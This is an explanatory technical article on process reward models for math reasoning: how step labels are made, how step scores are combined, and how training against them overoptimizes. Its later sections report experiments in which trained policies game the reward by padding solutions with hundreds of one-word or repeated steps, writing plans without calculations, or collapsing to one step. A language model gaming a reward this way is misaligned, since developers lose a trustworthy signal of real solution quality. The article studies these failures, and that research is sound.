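# Overoptimization of process reward models in reasoning training

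## What is a process reward model, and how is it used in training?

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that scores each step of a language model's written solution, usually to a mathematics problem. A step is a segment of the text, marked off by a line break, a number or a special token. Researchers use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, and also as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that were rewarded. Overoptimization occurs when this training continues past the point where a higher score still means a better solution. Most published evidence on how this happens with PRMs comes from mathematics and from small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

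Papers often discuss two other kinds of reward, usually as alternatives to the PRM. An outcome reward model (ORM) is also a learned model, but it gives one score to a whole solution. A verified outcome reward uses a rule or program instead of a learned model to compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0. Papers also call this a verifiable reward or a success reward.

### One problem, three rewards

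A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, sells 9 rolls, and packs the rest into bags that hold 5. How many bags does she need? The right answer is 3. Suppose a language model writes the four steps below. The ORM and PRM scores are illustrative.

| Step | Verified outcome reward | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four trays of 6 make 24 rolls. | | | 0.98 |
| 2. After the sale, 24 − 9 = 14 rolls remain. | | | 0.07 |
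| 3. 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8, so she needs 3 bags. | | | 0.12 |
| 4. The answer is 3. | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Step 2 contains an arithmetic error, since 24 − 9 is 15. Rounding in step 3 happens to cancel the error, so the final answer is correct and the verified outcome reward is 1. The ORM has no answer key, so it estimates from the text how likely the solution is to be correct, and a middling score is plausible here. Only the PRM scores show which step introduced the error.

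Language models do produce solutions like this. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one for a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model reached the correct total of 12 masks for two days, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

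At each step, the PRM takes as input the problem and everything written so far, which is why the low scores in the table persist after step 2. The right score for steps after the first error is partly a matter of convention. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, while other groups stop labelling there.

### Where the labels come from

Developers make a PRM by fine-tuning an ordinary language model on solutions with labeled steps, so that it learns to predict each step's label from the text up to and including that step. Most PRMs output only a score. Some, called generative PRMs, first write a critique and derive the score from it. In both cases, the scores can't be more meaningful than the labels, which developers usually get in one of three ways.

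The first way to get step labels is to pay people for them. For the dataset PRM800K, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had human labellers mark steps as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most from each label, the researchers mainly showed labellers solutions that their current best PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and they retrained the PRM between rounds. Human labels are expensive and can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are incorrect.

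Monte Carlo labelling produces step labels without human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took a solution up to a given step and had a second language model, the "completer", finish it eight times. The soft label for the step is the fraction of those eight endings that reached the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one ending was right and 0 if none was. This produced labels for roughly 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and 270,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset.

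The two methods disagree on step 2 of the baker's problem. A human would mark the step as negative because it contains an arithmetic error. A completer that continues from "14 rolls remain" will mostly divide by 5, round up and get the correct answer, 3. If seven of eight continuations do so, the step's soft label is 0.875 and its hard label is 1.

A third method is to ask a strong language model to judge each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group, compared all three. The team trained one PRM on 860,000 solutions labelled by Monte Carlo, another on the same solutions labelled by a 72-billion-parameter model, and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, if there is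 one. The score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. The PRM trained on human labels scored highest, at 56.5, despite having the smallest dataset. The PRM trained on the model's labels scored 46.5, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1.

When the researchers used each PRM to choose the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, though the gaps were tiny: 65.9% correct for Monte Carlo, 65.3% for the judge and 64.9% for human labels. They also tried keeping only the solutions on which the judge and the Monte Carlo method agreed about where the error was. This left 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. More sampling does not seem to fix Monte Carlo labels, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found them poorly correlated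 with human labels regardless of the number of completions or the strength of the model writing them.

### What a score means

The disagreement over step 2 arises because a PRM score can mean two different things. It can mean that the step is correct, which is a claim about the text already written, or that a correct answer is likely from that point, which is a forecast that depends on who continues the solution. Human labellers and language-model judges are asked whether the step is correct. Monte Carlo labels are forecasts, and Wang and colleagues explicitly define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

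The two definitions can label the same step differently. An incorrect step may still leave the model likely to reach the right answer, as in the baker's case, and a correct step may start an approach that the model is unlikely to finish. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, where they separate "value-based" from "correctness-based" labels. Zhang and colleagues would keep the name PRM for models that judge correctness and use "value models" for those that predict success. Usage has not settled, though. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) adopts the correctness definition but notes that other papers use the name for something closer to a value function, so it is worth checking which kind a given experiment used.

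Neither meaning covers whether the solution needed the step. Lightman and colleagues' labelling scheme drew that distinction with a neutral label, but their final scoring rule counted neutral steps as positive because this worked slightly better for choosing among solutions.

### The early case for scoring steps

Two papers made the case for step supervision. Both are old by the field's standards, but later work still relies on them. Their experiments were narrower than their reputation suggests.

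Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems answered wrongly, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one bad step. Without a reward model, final-answer error was similar whether the model was trained on final answers alone (23.5%) or trained to imitate human-written solutions (22.3%). Trace error differed much more, at 19.8% for the first method and 11.4% for the second.

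Reward models then reduced both final-answer error and trace error. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a reward model weighted the vote among them. For the model trained on human solutions, the PRM brought final-answer error to 14.1% and trace error to 3.5%. The ORM's error rates were only slightly higher, at 14.8% and 4.4%, perhaps because it had learned to check steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Trace error was measured on 200 problems per model by raters who often disagreed, so small differences in it mean little.

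Uesato and colleagues also trained against their PRM, but differently from later work. At each step, the policy (the language model in training) proposed 96 candidates, and the researchers kept the one with the highest PRM score and continued the solution from there, for at most 15 steps. They then fine-tuned the policy on the finished solutions. They compared scores only among candidates for the same step of the same solution, and never added them up. This gave 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% trace error, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the equivalent procedure with an ORM.

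Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the question in 2023 with a stronger base model (GPT-4), far more human labels and the harder MATH problems. They generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems and had each reward model choose one. The PRM chose correctly 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions, and the PRM's lead widened as the number of candidates grew. On recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen before, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

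The large PRM and ORM were trained on quite different data, so Lightman and colleagues added a controlled comparison. They used the large PRM as a stand-in for human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with different kinds of label. Step labels produced better reward models at every dataset size. They suggested that step supervision performed weakly in the earlier DeepMind work because it used few labels, which seems reasonable.

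Process reward models were appealing partly because they seemed safer. Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding each step directly encourages reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding only the result can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to produce the right result. They concluded that the safer method was in this case also the more capable one. But they never trained the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, which they say was outside their scope. They only tested how well reward models choose among solutions that a fixed model has already written.

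### From choosing solutions to changing them

When a PRM only ranks finished samples, an inflated score may cause a flawed solution to be selected for one problem, but it doesn't change the model that generated the solution or affect the next problem. Ranking requires a single score for each solution, so the step scores must be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Wang and colleagues took the minimum.

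Training is different because the scores change what the policy writes next. If the PRM scores some type of step too high, the policy will write more steps of that type, and the PRM will then score text that looks less and less like the solutions it was trained on.

In each round of training, the policy samples several solutions to a problem, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the core of this procedure as sampling generations and rating them with a reward model. The return is the total reward that training credits to a solution, or to the part of it from a given step onward.

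On an easy problem, nearly every solution earns a 1, so a 1 gives little information. Training therefore subtracts a baseline from the return. The difference, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update reinforces a piece of text. A popular baseline is the average reward over a group of solutions to the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* introduced this approach as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and used 64 samples per question. If three of four solutions to the baker's problem are right, the average reward is 0.75, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong one has −0.75. GRPO also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes them about 0.58 and −1.73. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), instead trains a separate value model to supply the baseline.

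With only a verified outcome reward, every token (a word or word fragment) in a solution gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the slip in step 2 of the baker's solution along with the rest. With step rewards, the advantage can differ between tokens. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes a form of GRPO that first normalizes the step rewards across the group. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards for all steps that end at or after that token, so each step is credited with its own score and the scores of all later steps.

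There is one more ingredient, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, put the pieces together in an objective that, for a PRM, amounts to this:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(q,p^{(k)}\big)+\mathrm{Correct}(q,s)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid q)}\right]$$

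Here $q$ is the question and $s$ is a solution with $K$ steps, sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The prefix $p^{(k)}$ is the solution up to and including step $k$, and $r$ is the PRM's score for that step. $\mathrm{Correct}(q,s)$ is the verified outcome reward, and the dense coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the step scores relative to it. Training tries to raise the expectation, which is the average over questions and sampled solutions.

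The last term compares the solution's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before reinforcement learning. Averaged over solutions, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty is often light. Both *DeepSeekMath* and *Math-Shepherd* set its coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.04. If a solution is 100 times more probable than under the reference model, the penalty is then about 0.18, less than a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

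If $\alpha$ is 1 and we ignore the penalty, the four step scores in the baker's solution add up to 1.32 and the correct answer adds 1, for a return of 2.32. The return from step 3 onward is 1.27. If $\alpha$ is 0, the step scores drop out, leaving ordinary training on the verified outcome reward, which most researchers adopted after it produced strong results on its own.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better solution

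The general danger of training against a learned reward was known before anyone had trained on step scores at scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using one large "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the gold model, then optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher learned reward still means better true performance.

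They saw the same rise and fall whether they trained the policy by reinforcement learning or chose the best of $n$ samples. The gold score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ for selection and $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants unrelated to the coefficients in the training objective. Lightman and colleagues also saw mild overoptimization from selection. On the easiest fifth of their problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as it had more samples to choose from, but the PRM's did not.

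With best-of-$n$ selection, KL divergence grows more slowly, only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of solutions sampled. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions gives a divergence of about 6.5 nats (the natural unit of KL divergence) by the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton use. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Adding the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It acted like early stopping, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

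Training a reward model on more data raises the amount of optimization it can safely support, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-standard experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The true gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is here the divergence budget. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimization adds no true reward and risks losing some, so doubling the useful budget requires squaring the number of comparisons. Both this study and the 2022 one concern reward models that score whole responses. It is a natural assumption, but still an assumption, that step scores follow similar curves.

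Reward hacking, which overlaps with overoptimization but is distinct from it, is behaviour that earns high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Overoptimization is a relation between the curves for proxy reward and real quality. It can arise from noise in the proxy alone, because training selects for real quality and also for errors that happen to raise the score. Finding reward hacking requires reading the solutions, because the term refers to what the policy has learned to write.

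## Why can adding up step scores reward extra steps?

Most PRMs output a probability, so every step score lies between 0 and 1. If training adds the scores up, each extra step raises the return, even one that the PRM rates as almost certainly wrong. In the baker's problem, the arithmetic error in step 2 added 0.07.

Suppose every step scores at least some small amount $\varepsilon > 0$. The scores of a solution with $K$ steps then add up to at least $\varepsilon K$, so a policy can raise the total without limit by writing more steps. A verified outcome reward is given only once per solution, so the step total can eventually exceed it. Gao and colleagues point out that unnecessary steps can in this way drive the return towards infinity without making the policy any more accurate.

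Even with a better PRM, the policy would still have an incentive to add steps. Restating a correct result is itself correct, so a PRM that judges correctness should score the restatement near 1. A PRM that predicts success should leave its score unchanged, since a harmless restatement doesn't affect the chance of reaching the right answer. Most ordinary steps don't affect it either, according to *VinePPO* (2024), a paper on how to credit individual steps. When the policy is about to solve a problem, a perfect predictor would score every filler step near 1.

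The problem did not show up when researchers used PRMs to rank finished solutions, because they multiplied the step scores or took the lowest. Reinforcement learning normally adds them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out this mismatch in a post about PURE, their method for training with PRMs, and argue that the minimum or the product suits reasoning better than the sum.

### How much padding is worth a correct answer?

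Gao and colleagues report the step scores for one solution from a policy they had trained with summed PRM scores. The first five steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, and a later step containing a single symbol scored 0.20. The first five were only headings, such as "Establish formula", but this example assumes that they do useful work. In these experiments, the step scores had a weight of 1 and a correct final answer was worth 5.

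The five step scores add up to 4.78, which is the return if the answer is wrong. A correct answer raises the return to 9.78. The policy can make up this difference of 5 by adding 25 padding steps that score 0.20 each. With 26, the padded wrong solution has a higher return than the short correct one, before subtracting the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

A solution can be both correct and padded, and would then earn 14.78 here. Accuracy suffers because the update compares solutions with each other. Suppose the policy samples the short correct solution, with a return of 9.78, and a wrong one with 60 padding steps, with a return of 16.78. Their average is 13.28, so the correct solution has an advantage of −3.5 and the wrong one +3.5. The update then makes the correct solution less likely. When solutions differ by hundreds of steps, the reward of 5 for a correct answer has little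 effect on this comparison.

Gao and colleagues print a solution with a return of 146.42. At 0.20 per step, it would take about 700 padding steps to reach that return.

They also tested for this incentive without training a model. They took a solution to a problem about sharing out baseball cards and padded it by hand, once with nonsense steps such as "Step done" and once with repeats of a middle step. Both padded versions had far higher summed returns than the original.

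### What holds the total down?

In practice, solutions always have a maximum length. The PURE experiments allowed 8,192 tokens per solution, enough for about 2,000 filler steps of four tokens each. At 0.20 per step, these would earn roughly 400, or 80 times the reward for a correct answer in the example.

The drift penalty limits padding less as the padding gets longer. Gao and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.1, so the penalty cancels the reward for a padding step worth 0.20 when the trained model makes that step about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does (a rise of 2 in its log-probability). The penalty on each of the first few padding steps will probably exceed 0.20, because the reference model rarely produces them. But language models tend to continue a pattern, so after a page of near-identical steps the reference model also assigns a high probability to another, and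 the penalty for each further repeat approaches zero. If the early penalties total 3, the reward from 15 padding steps offsets them.

Discounting does put a ceiling on the total. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, the paper on PURE, write the standard value of a step as the expectation of

$$\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When $\gamma$ is 1, as *Logs of PURE*, the project's training records, point out, this is a plain sum. When it is below 1, endless padding at a score of $u$ is worth at most $u/(1-\gamma)$. For padding at 0.20, that is 2 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 20 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

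Discounting also shrinks the reward for a correct answer, because that reward comes at the end and padding delays it. In the example, one more padding step gains about 0.20 and loses $5(1-\gamma)$, and these balance when $\gamma$ is about 0.96. Above that value, padding raises the discounted total even in a correct solution. With a lower $\gamma$, it does so only in wrong solutions, which have no answer reward to delay. Lowering $\gamma$ therefore reduces the incentive to pad, but it also gives early steps less credit for the final answer. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first step of a 30-step solution gets less than 5% of the credit, even though an early choice of approach may have determined whether the answer was correct.

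The effect of discounting also depends on the unit it applies to. PURE's formulas discount per token, so a factor of 0.99 reduces rewards after a 20-token step by 18% but rewards after a two-token step by only 2%. Very short filler steps therefore reduce later rewards the least.

### Other ways to combine the scores

The table shows scores for the same five useful steps under five aggregation rules, first alone and then with 25 padding steps. The padding steps score 0.20 in one version and 0.97 in the other, as repeats of a good step might.

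| Aggregation rule | Five useful steps | With 25 steps at 0.20 | With 25 steps at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 9.78 | 29.03 |
| Mean | 0.956 | 0.326 | 0.968 |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Product | 0.798 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.373 |
| Last step | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Only the sum rises with both kinds of padding. The mean rises if the padding scores above the current mean. The last-step score doesn't depend on the amount of padding, but adding one high-scoring closing line is enough to raise it.

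Appending steps can't raise the minimum step score, because the lowest-scoring step is still there. To raise it, the policy has to rewrite or delete that step. Rewriting it may correct the error, as intended, but deleting it may just leave out the calculation that exposed the error.

Appending a step can't raise the product of the step scores either, as long as no score exceeds 1. If the other scores stay the same, replacing a step with a higher-scoring one raises the product, and so does deleting a step that scores below 1. Cheng and colleagues decided against using the product in PURE because it shrinks towards zero in long solutions and cannot handle negative scores. For instance, two bad steps scored at −0.5 each multiply to +0.25.

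Using the minimum step score favors short solutions more mildly. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a low score, 19% of four-step solutions and 40% of ten-step solutions will contain at least one. The low score may also be the PRM's mistake, a weakness that Shihab and Afrin (2026) acknowledge in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*.

### How far can padding move a mean?

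Shihab and Afrin give the exact change. If a solution has $k$ steps with a mean score of $\bar r$, and someone appends $m$ steps with a mean score of $\bar u$, the solution's mean changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

The new total is $k\bar r+m\bar u$. Dividing by $k+m$ and subtracting $\bar r$ gives the formula. This assumes the original scores don't change, which is true when the padding comes at the end, because a PRM usually scores each step using only the text up to that point.

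Padding cannot move the mean past $\bar u$, so the incentive to pad is bounded. But it favours weak solutions, because mediocre filler raises their mean and lowers that of strong ones. Adding 12 filler steps at 0.5 raises the mean of the baker's flawed solution from 0.33 to 0.46, but lowers the mean of the five useful steps from 0.956 to 0.63.

Some rules lie between the mean and the minimum. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object that summing or averaging gives every step equal credit, whether or not it caused the failure. They instead take a weighted average of the steps' error probabilities, in which steps more likely to be wrong count for more. A temperature setting moves the result from the plain mean (high temperature) towards the error probability of the single worst step (low temperature). They use this to train a PRM from final answers alone, not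 to train a policy, but padding affects the average in the same way. In the baker's solution, treat one minus the PRM score as the error probability and add 12 filler steps, each with an error probability of 0.03. At a temperature of 1, which they used in their main experiments, the combined error estimate falls from 0.78 to 0.33. At a temperature of 0.1, it stays at 0.90.

### Padding tests on real PRMs

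Whether padding raises the mean step score depends on how the PRM scores the added steps. Shihab and Afrin started from 107 correct solutions to GSM8K problems and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the PRM's score. They tried 45 candidate edits per solution, built from templates such as filler checks, confident conclusions and repeated assertions.

When a solution's score was the mean of its step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 44 edits succeeded, with a largest gain of 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the score was the minimum step score, one edit succeeded. The typical successful edit gave a plausible wrong answer and then several fluent verification steps, which raised the mean because they scored above the solution's average. Edits that exploited the mean worked on about 17% of the problems, but the gain exceeded 0.1 on only 3.7%.

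A second search suggests that the filler did not have to be persuasive. Every edit mechanically changed the final number, and some also added contentless filler or restated the goal. All 47 edits that raised the mean included this padding. Edits that only dropped a step, swapped the numbers in a calculation or changed an intermediate number never raised it.

The one success against the minimum doesn't contradict the formula, because the edits also changed the final answer instead of only appending text. The minimum did less well on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, where the search found 41 successful edits against the mean and 19 against the minimum. The largest gain was 0.232 against the mean and 0.020 against the minimum, so the minimum reduced the size of the gains more than the number of successful edits.

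Results also vary a lot between PRMs. On a model from the RLHFlow project, hundreds of edits raised the mean, but never by more than 0.005. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (*EST-PRM*, 2026) saw a similar contrast when they added redundant restatements or checks to 4,687 solutions without changing the answer, and counted how often the score rose by more than 10%.

| PRM | Solutions whose score rose by more than 10% | Correlation of original scores with correctness |
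|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 0.40 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 0.38 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 0.41 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 0.10 |

The RLHFlow model's scores had little to do with correctness to begin with, so its apparent robustness here isn't meaningful. The formula can also lower scores. Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly, by 0.027, because the inserted steps scored a little below the original ones.

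Both studies tested PRMs of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using edits that people designed in advance. A policy in training could find other edits. If the step scores were summed, it would need little search to raise the reward, because adding any step with a positive score increases the sum.

### When extra steps cost reward

An extra step raises the sum only if its score is above zero, so whether extra steps are rewarded depends on where the scale puts zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a step reward equal to the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct, which is never positive. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so each step lowers the total unless the PRM gives it a probability of 1.

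Under this rule the five useful steps add up to −0.23, and a single step scoring 0.80 would give about the same total. With a reward of 5 for a correct answer, the policy would still gain by writing the steps on a problem it can solve, but on one it can't solve, it would get the highest total by stopping at once. The same is true of any PRM whose scores are mostly negative. If steps average −0.3, ten steps lower the total by 3, while one lowers it by only 0.3.

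A tempting compromise is to subtract a constant from each score. With a constant of 0.5, filler at 0.20 loses 0.30 per step, but repeats of a step that scored 0.97 still gain 0.47 each. Stopping those repeats takes a constant of at least 0.97, and then almost every honest step costs reward too. In the tests with padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that a constant penalty still left nonsense steps and repeated middle steps with much higher returns than the original. When they repeated only the last sentence, enough copies beat the original both under this penalty and when they divided each score by the number of steps. (Their own remedy, Clip, instead caps every step's reward at zero.)

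Training runs have produced both too many steps and too few. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that step counts grew when the reward included the average step score, and that solutions collapsed to a single step under a method that divided step rewards by the step count. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) similarly warns that directly penalizing tokens can lead a model to drop its reasoning altogether late in training.

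### A baseline that charged for each step

Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem with PURE because of the baseline they used. PURE transforms the step rewards so that they add up to roughly the lowest score in the solution, however many steps it has, which should remove the incentive to add steps. But in one version, the researchers subtracted the average reward per step in the other solutions to the same problem from every step reward, which made the total depend on the number of steps again.

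Leave out the verified outcome reward and set the discount factor to 1. For a solution with $n$ steps, the advantage of the first step is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-b)=R-nb$$

where $r_j$ is the transformed reward of step $j$, $R$ is their total, and $b$ is the average reward per step in the other solutions. Suppose every solution has a total of 0.6 and the others have five steps each, so $b$ is 0.12. A five-step solution gets an advantage of 0. With ten steps the advantage is −0.6, and with one step it is +0.48, although all three have the same total reward.

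A baseline normally affects only how noisy the updates are, because it doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. Here the amount subtracted depends on the number of steps, so it is in effect a penalty on each step, or a bonus if the average reward is negative. The penalty also grows as the policy shifts toward shorter solutions. Once the other solutions have one step each, $b$ is 0.6, and a five-step solution gets −2.4.

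*Logs of PURE* shows the run converging to one step per answer, with a very large number of tokens in that step. PURE treated a double line break as the end of a step, so the policy could do this without reasoning any less, just by no longer writing double line breaks. In one example from *Stop Summation*, a response works through a triangle problem in a single unbroken step and gets √545 instead of the correct 30. The PRM could give only one score to the whole text, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Cheng and colleagues switched to a baseline that subtracts the same number from every token's return, regardless of how many steps remain.

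## What happened when models were trained against process reward models?

In most published experiments that trained a policy directly on PRM scores, the scores rose and accuracy fell. One policy raised its scores by writing hundreds of one-word steps, and another by answering every problem with the same harmless sentence. The outcome seems to depend mainly on how the researchers combined the step scores and on what the PRM scored highly.

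In October 2024, Gao and colleagues cited *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024), which found that PPO training with a reward model made performance worse. Gao and colleagues also examined the text the policy generated.

### Hundreds of tiny steps

Their policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, and their PRM started from the same model. They labelled the PRM's training data by the Monte Carlo method, with hard labels and a 7-billion-parameter completer. They then trained the policy with PPO. On every problem, the reward was the sum of the PRM's step scores, plus 5 if the final answer was correct.

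The table shows accuracy on the MATH test problems. "Greedy" means the model always took its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Verified outcome reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| The same plus an ORM's score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
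| The same plus step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| The same plus normalized step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| The same plus normalized step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |

Adding the outcome reward model's score to the verified outcome reward made no difference. Adding the process reward model's step scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half of what it was before training after just one of five planned epochs, and accuracy was even lower in later epochs.

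The normalized version used the method from *DeepSeekMath*, which rescales the step scores before training on them. This delayed the decline in performance until the third epoch but did not prevent it. After the second epoch, the model was about as good as one trained on final answers alone, so a run stopped there would have shown no sign of the decline.

As training on the raw step scores went on, the solutions grew longer and had more steps, but the steps shrank to single words or even emoji. One solution, with a return of 146.42, was an attempt to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its fifth step was just the word "Solve", which the PRM scored at 0.93. The steps "ready" and "nothing", near the end, scored 0.12 and 0.13.

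These scores point to two separate faults. The PRM gave the padding low scores, and padding increased the total reward only because training added up scores that were all positive. But the PRM also rated "Solve" as almost certainly correct when the policy had solved nothing, and combining the scores differently would not have fixed that.

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) saw similar growth in a larger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (This is not the Qwen team that compared labelling methods.) They trained it on about 57,000 problems without checking any final answers. They used RLOO, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. They tried an ordinary PRM and also PQM, a reward model that learns to rank the steps of a solution against each other. Both were trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data.

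With both, the reward rose quickly, the responses got longer and accuracy fell. To measure repetition, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of two-word sequences in a response that were duplicates, did the same for three-word sequences, and took the larger share. It came close to its maximum of 1.

In one published response, the policy tries to find the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. It correctly works out that the fifth term is 9, so it only needs to multiply by 9 to get 81. Instead, it writes a wrong product, starts the problem again, repeats a heading about the first nine terms, and ends in a string of fragments such as "Let" and "Let9". In another response, to a problem about counting a town's residents, the policy defines the sets correctly and then repeatedly writes an unrelated instruction to find the values of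 a function.

### Plans without calculations

A weak PRM could explain some of this, but the PRM in PURE was good by the usual measure. Cheng and colleagues trained it on the human labels in PRM800K, and it scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best open PRM in the benchmark's own comparison. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, sampling eight solutions to each.

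With summed scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. Each training step samples solutions to 64 problems and then updates the policy, so the policy had trained on about 1,600 problems by then, a fifth of the dataset. By training step 80, its average score on five competition-level benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. A second run with summed scores and a verified outcome reward on a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point.

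Cheng and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "only thinking, not solving". In their example, the task is to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12. The policy writes seven steps with headings. The steps are plans to rewrite the terms using identities, combine the constants, look for relationships between the angles and, in step 7, add everything up to get the final value, but the policy never puts in a number or gives an answer.

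A solution from training shows how the policy could learn this. It has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. This PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as incorrect. The planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the scores of the six calculation steps add up to −0.17. Without the baseline and the drift penalty, the returns from each planning step onward are all positive (2.54, 1.57 and 0.82), so the update makes planning more likely.

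The calculation begins at the fourth step. The PRM scored this step at 0.90, but mistakes follow it, so the return from that point is −0.17 and the update makes the step less likely. Training on summed scores therefore discourages a policy that often makes mistakes from starting the calculation at all, even when the first line is right. When Cheng and colleagues used their minimum-based reward on the same solution, the update made every step less likely and reduced the likelihood of the first incorrect step the most.

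### Replies with nothing to mark wrong

The minimum-based reward worked well at first. Cheng and colleagues trained three base models on it without checking final answers. At the best checkpoint, two of the three did slightly better than the same models trained on verified answers (49.3% against 48.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B), and the third did about as well. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500.

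At training step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues recorded correctness but did not use it in training. They saw the same pattern in every run that relied on the PRM alone. This is classic overoptimization, a real gain followed by a loss. The good results therefore depend on stopping in time, and Cheng and colleagues could pick the best checkpoint only because they had benchmarks with known answers.

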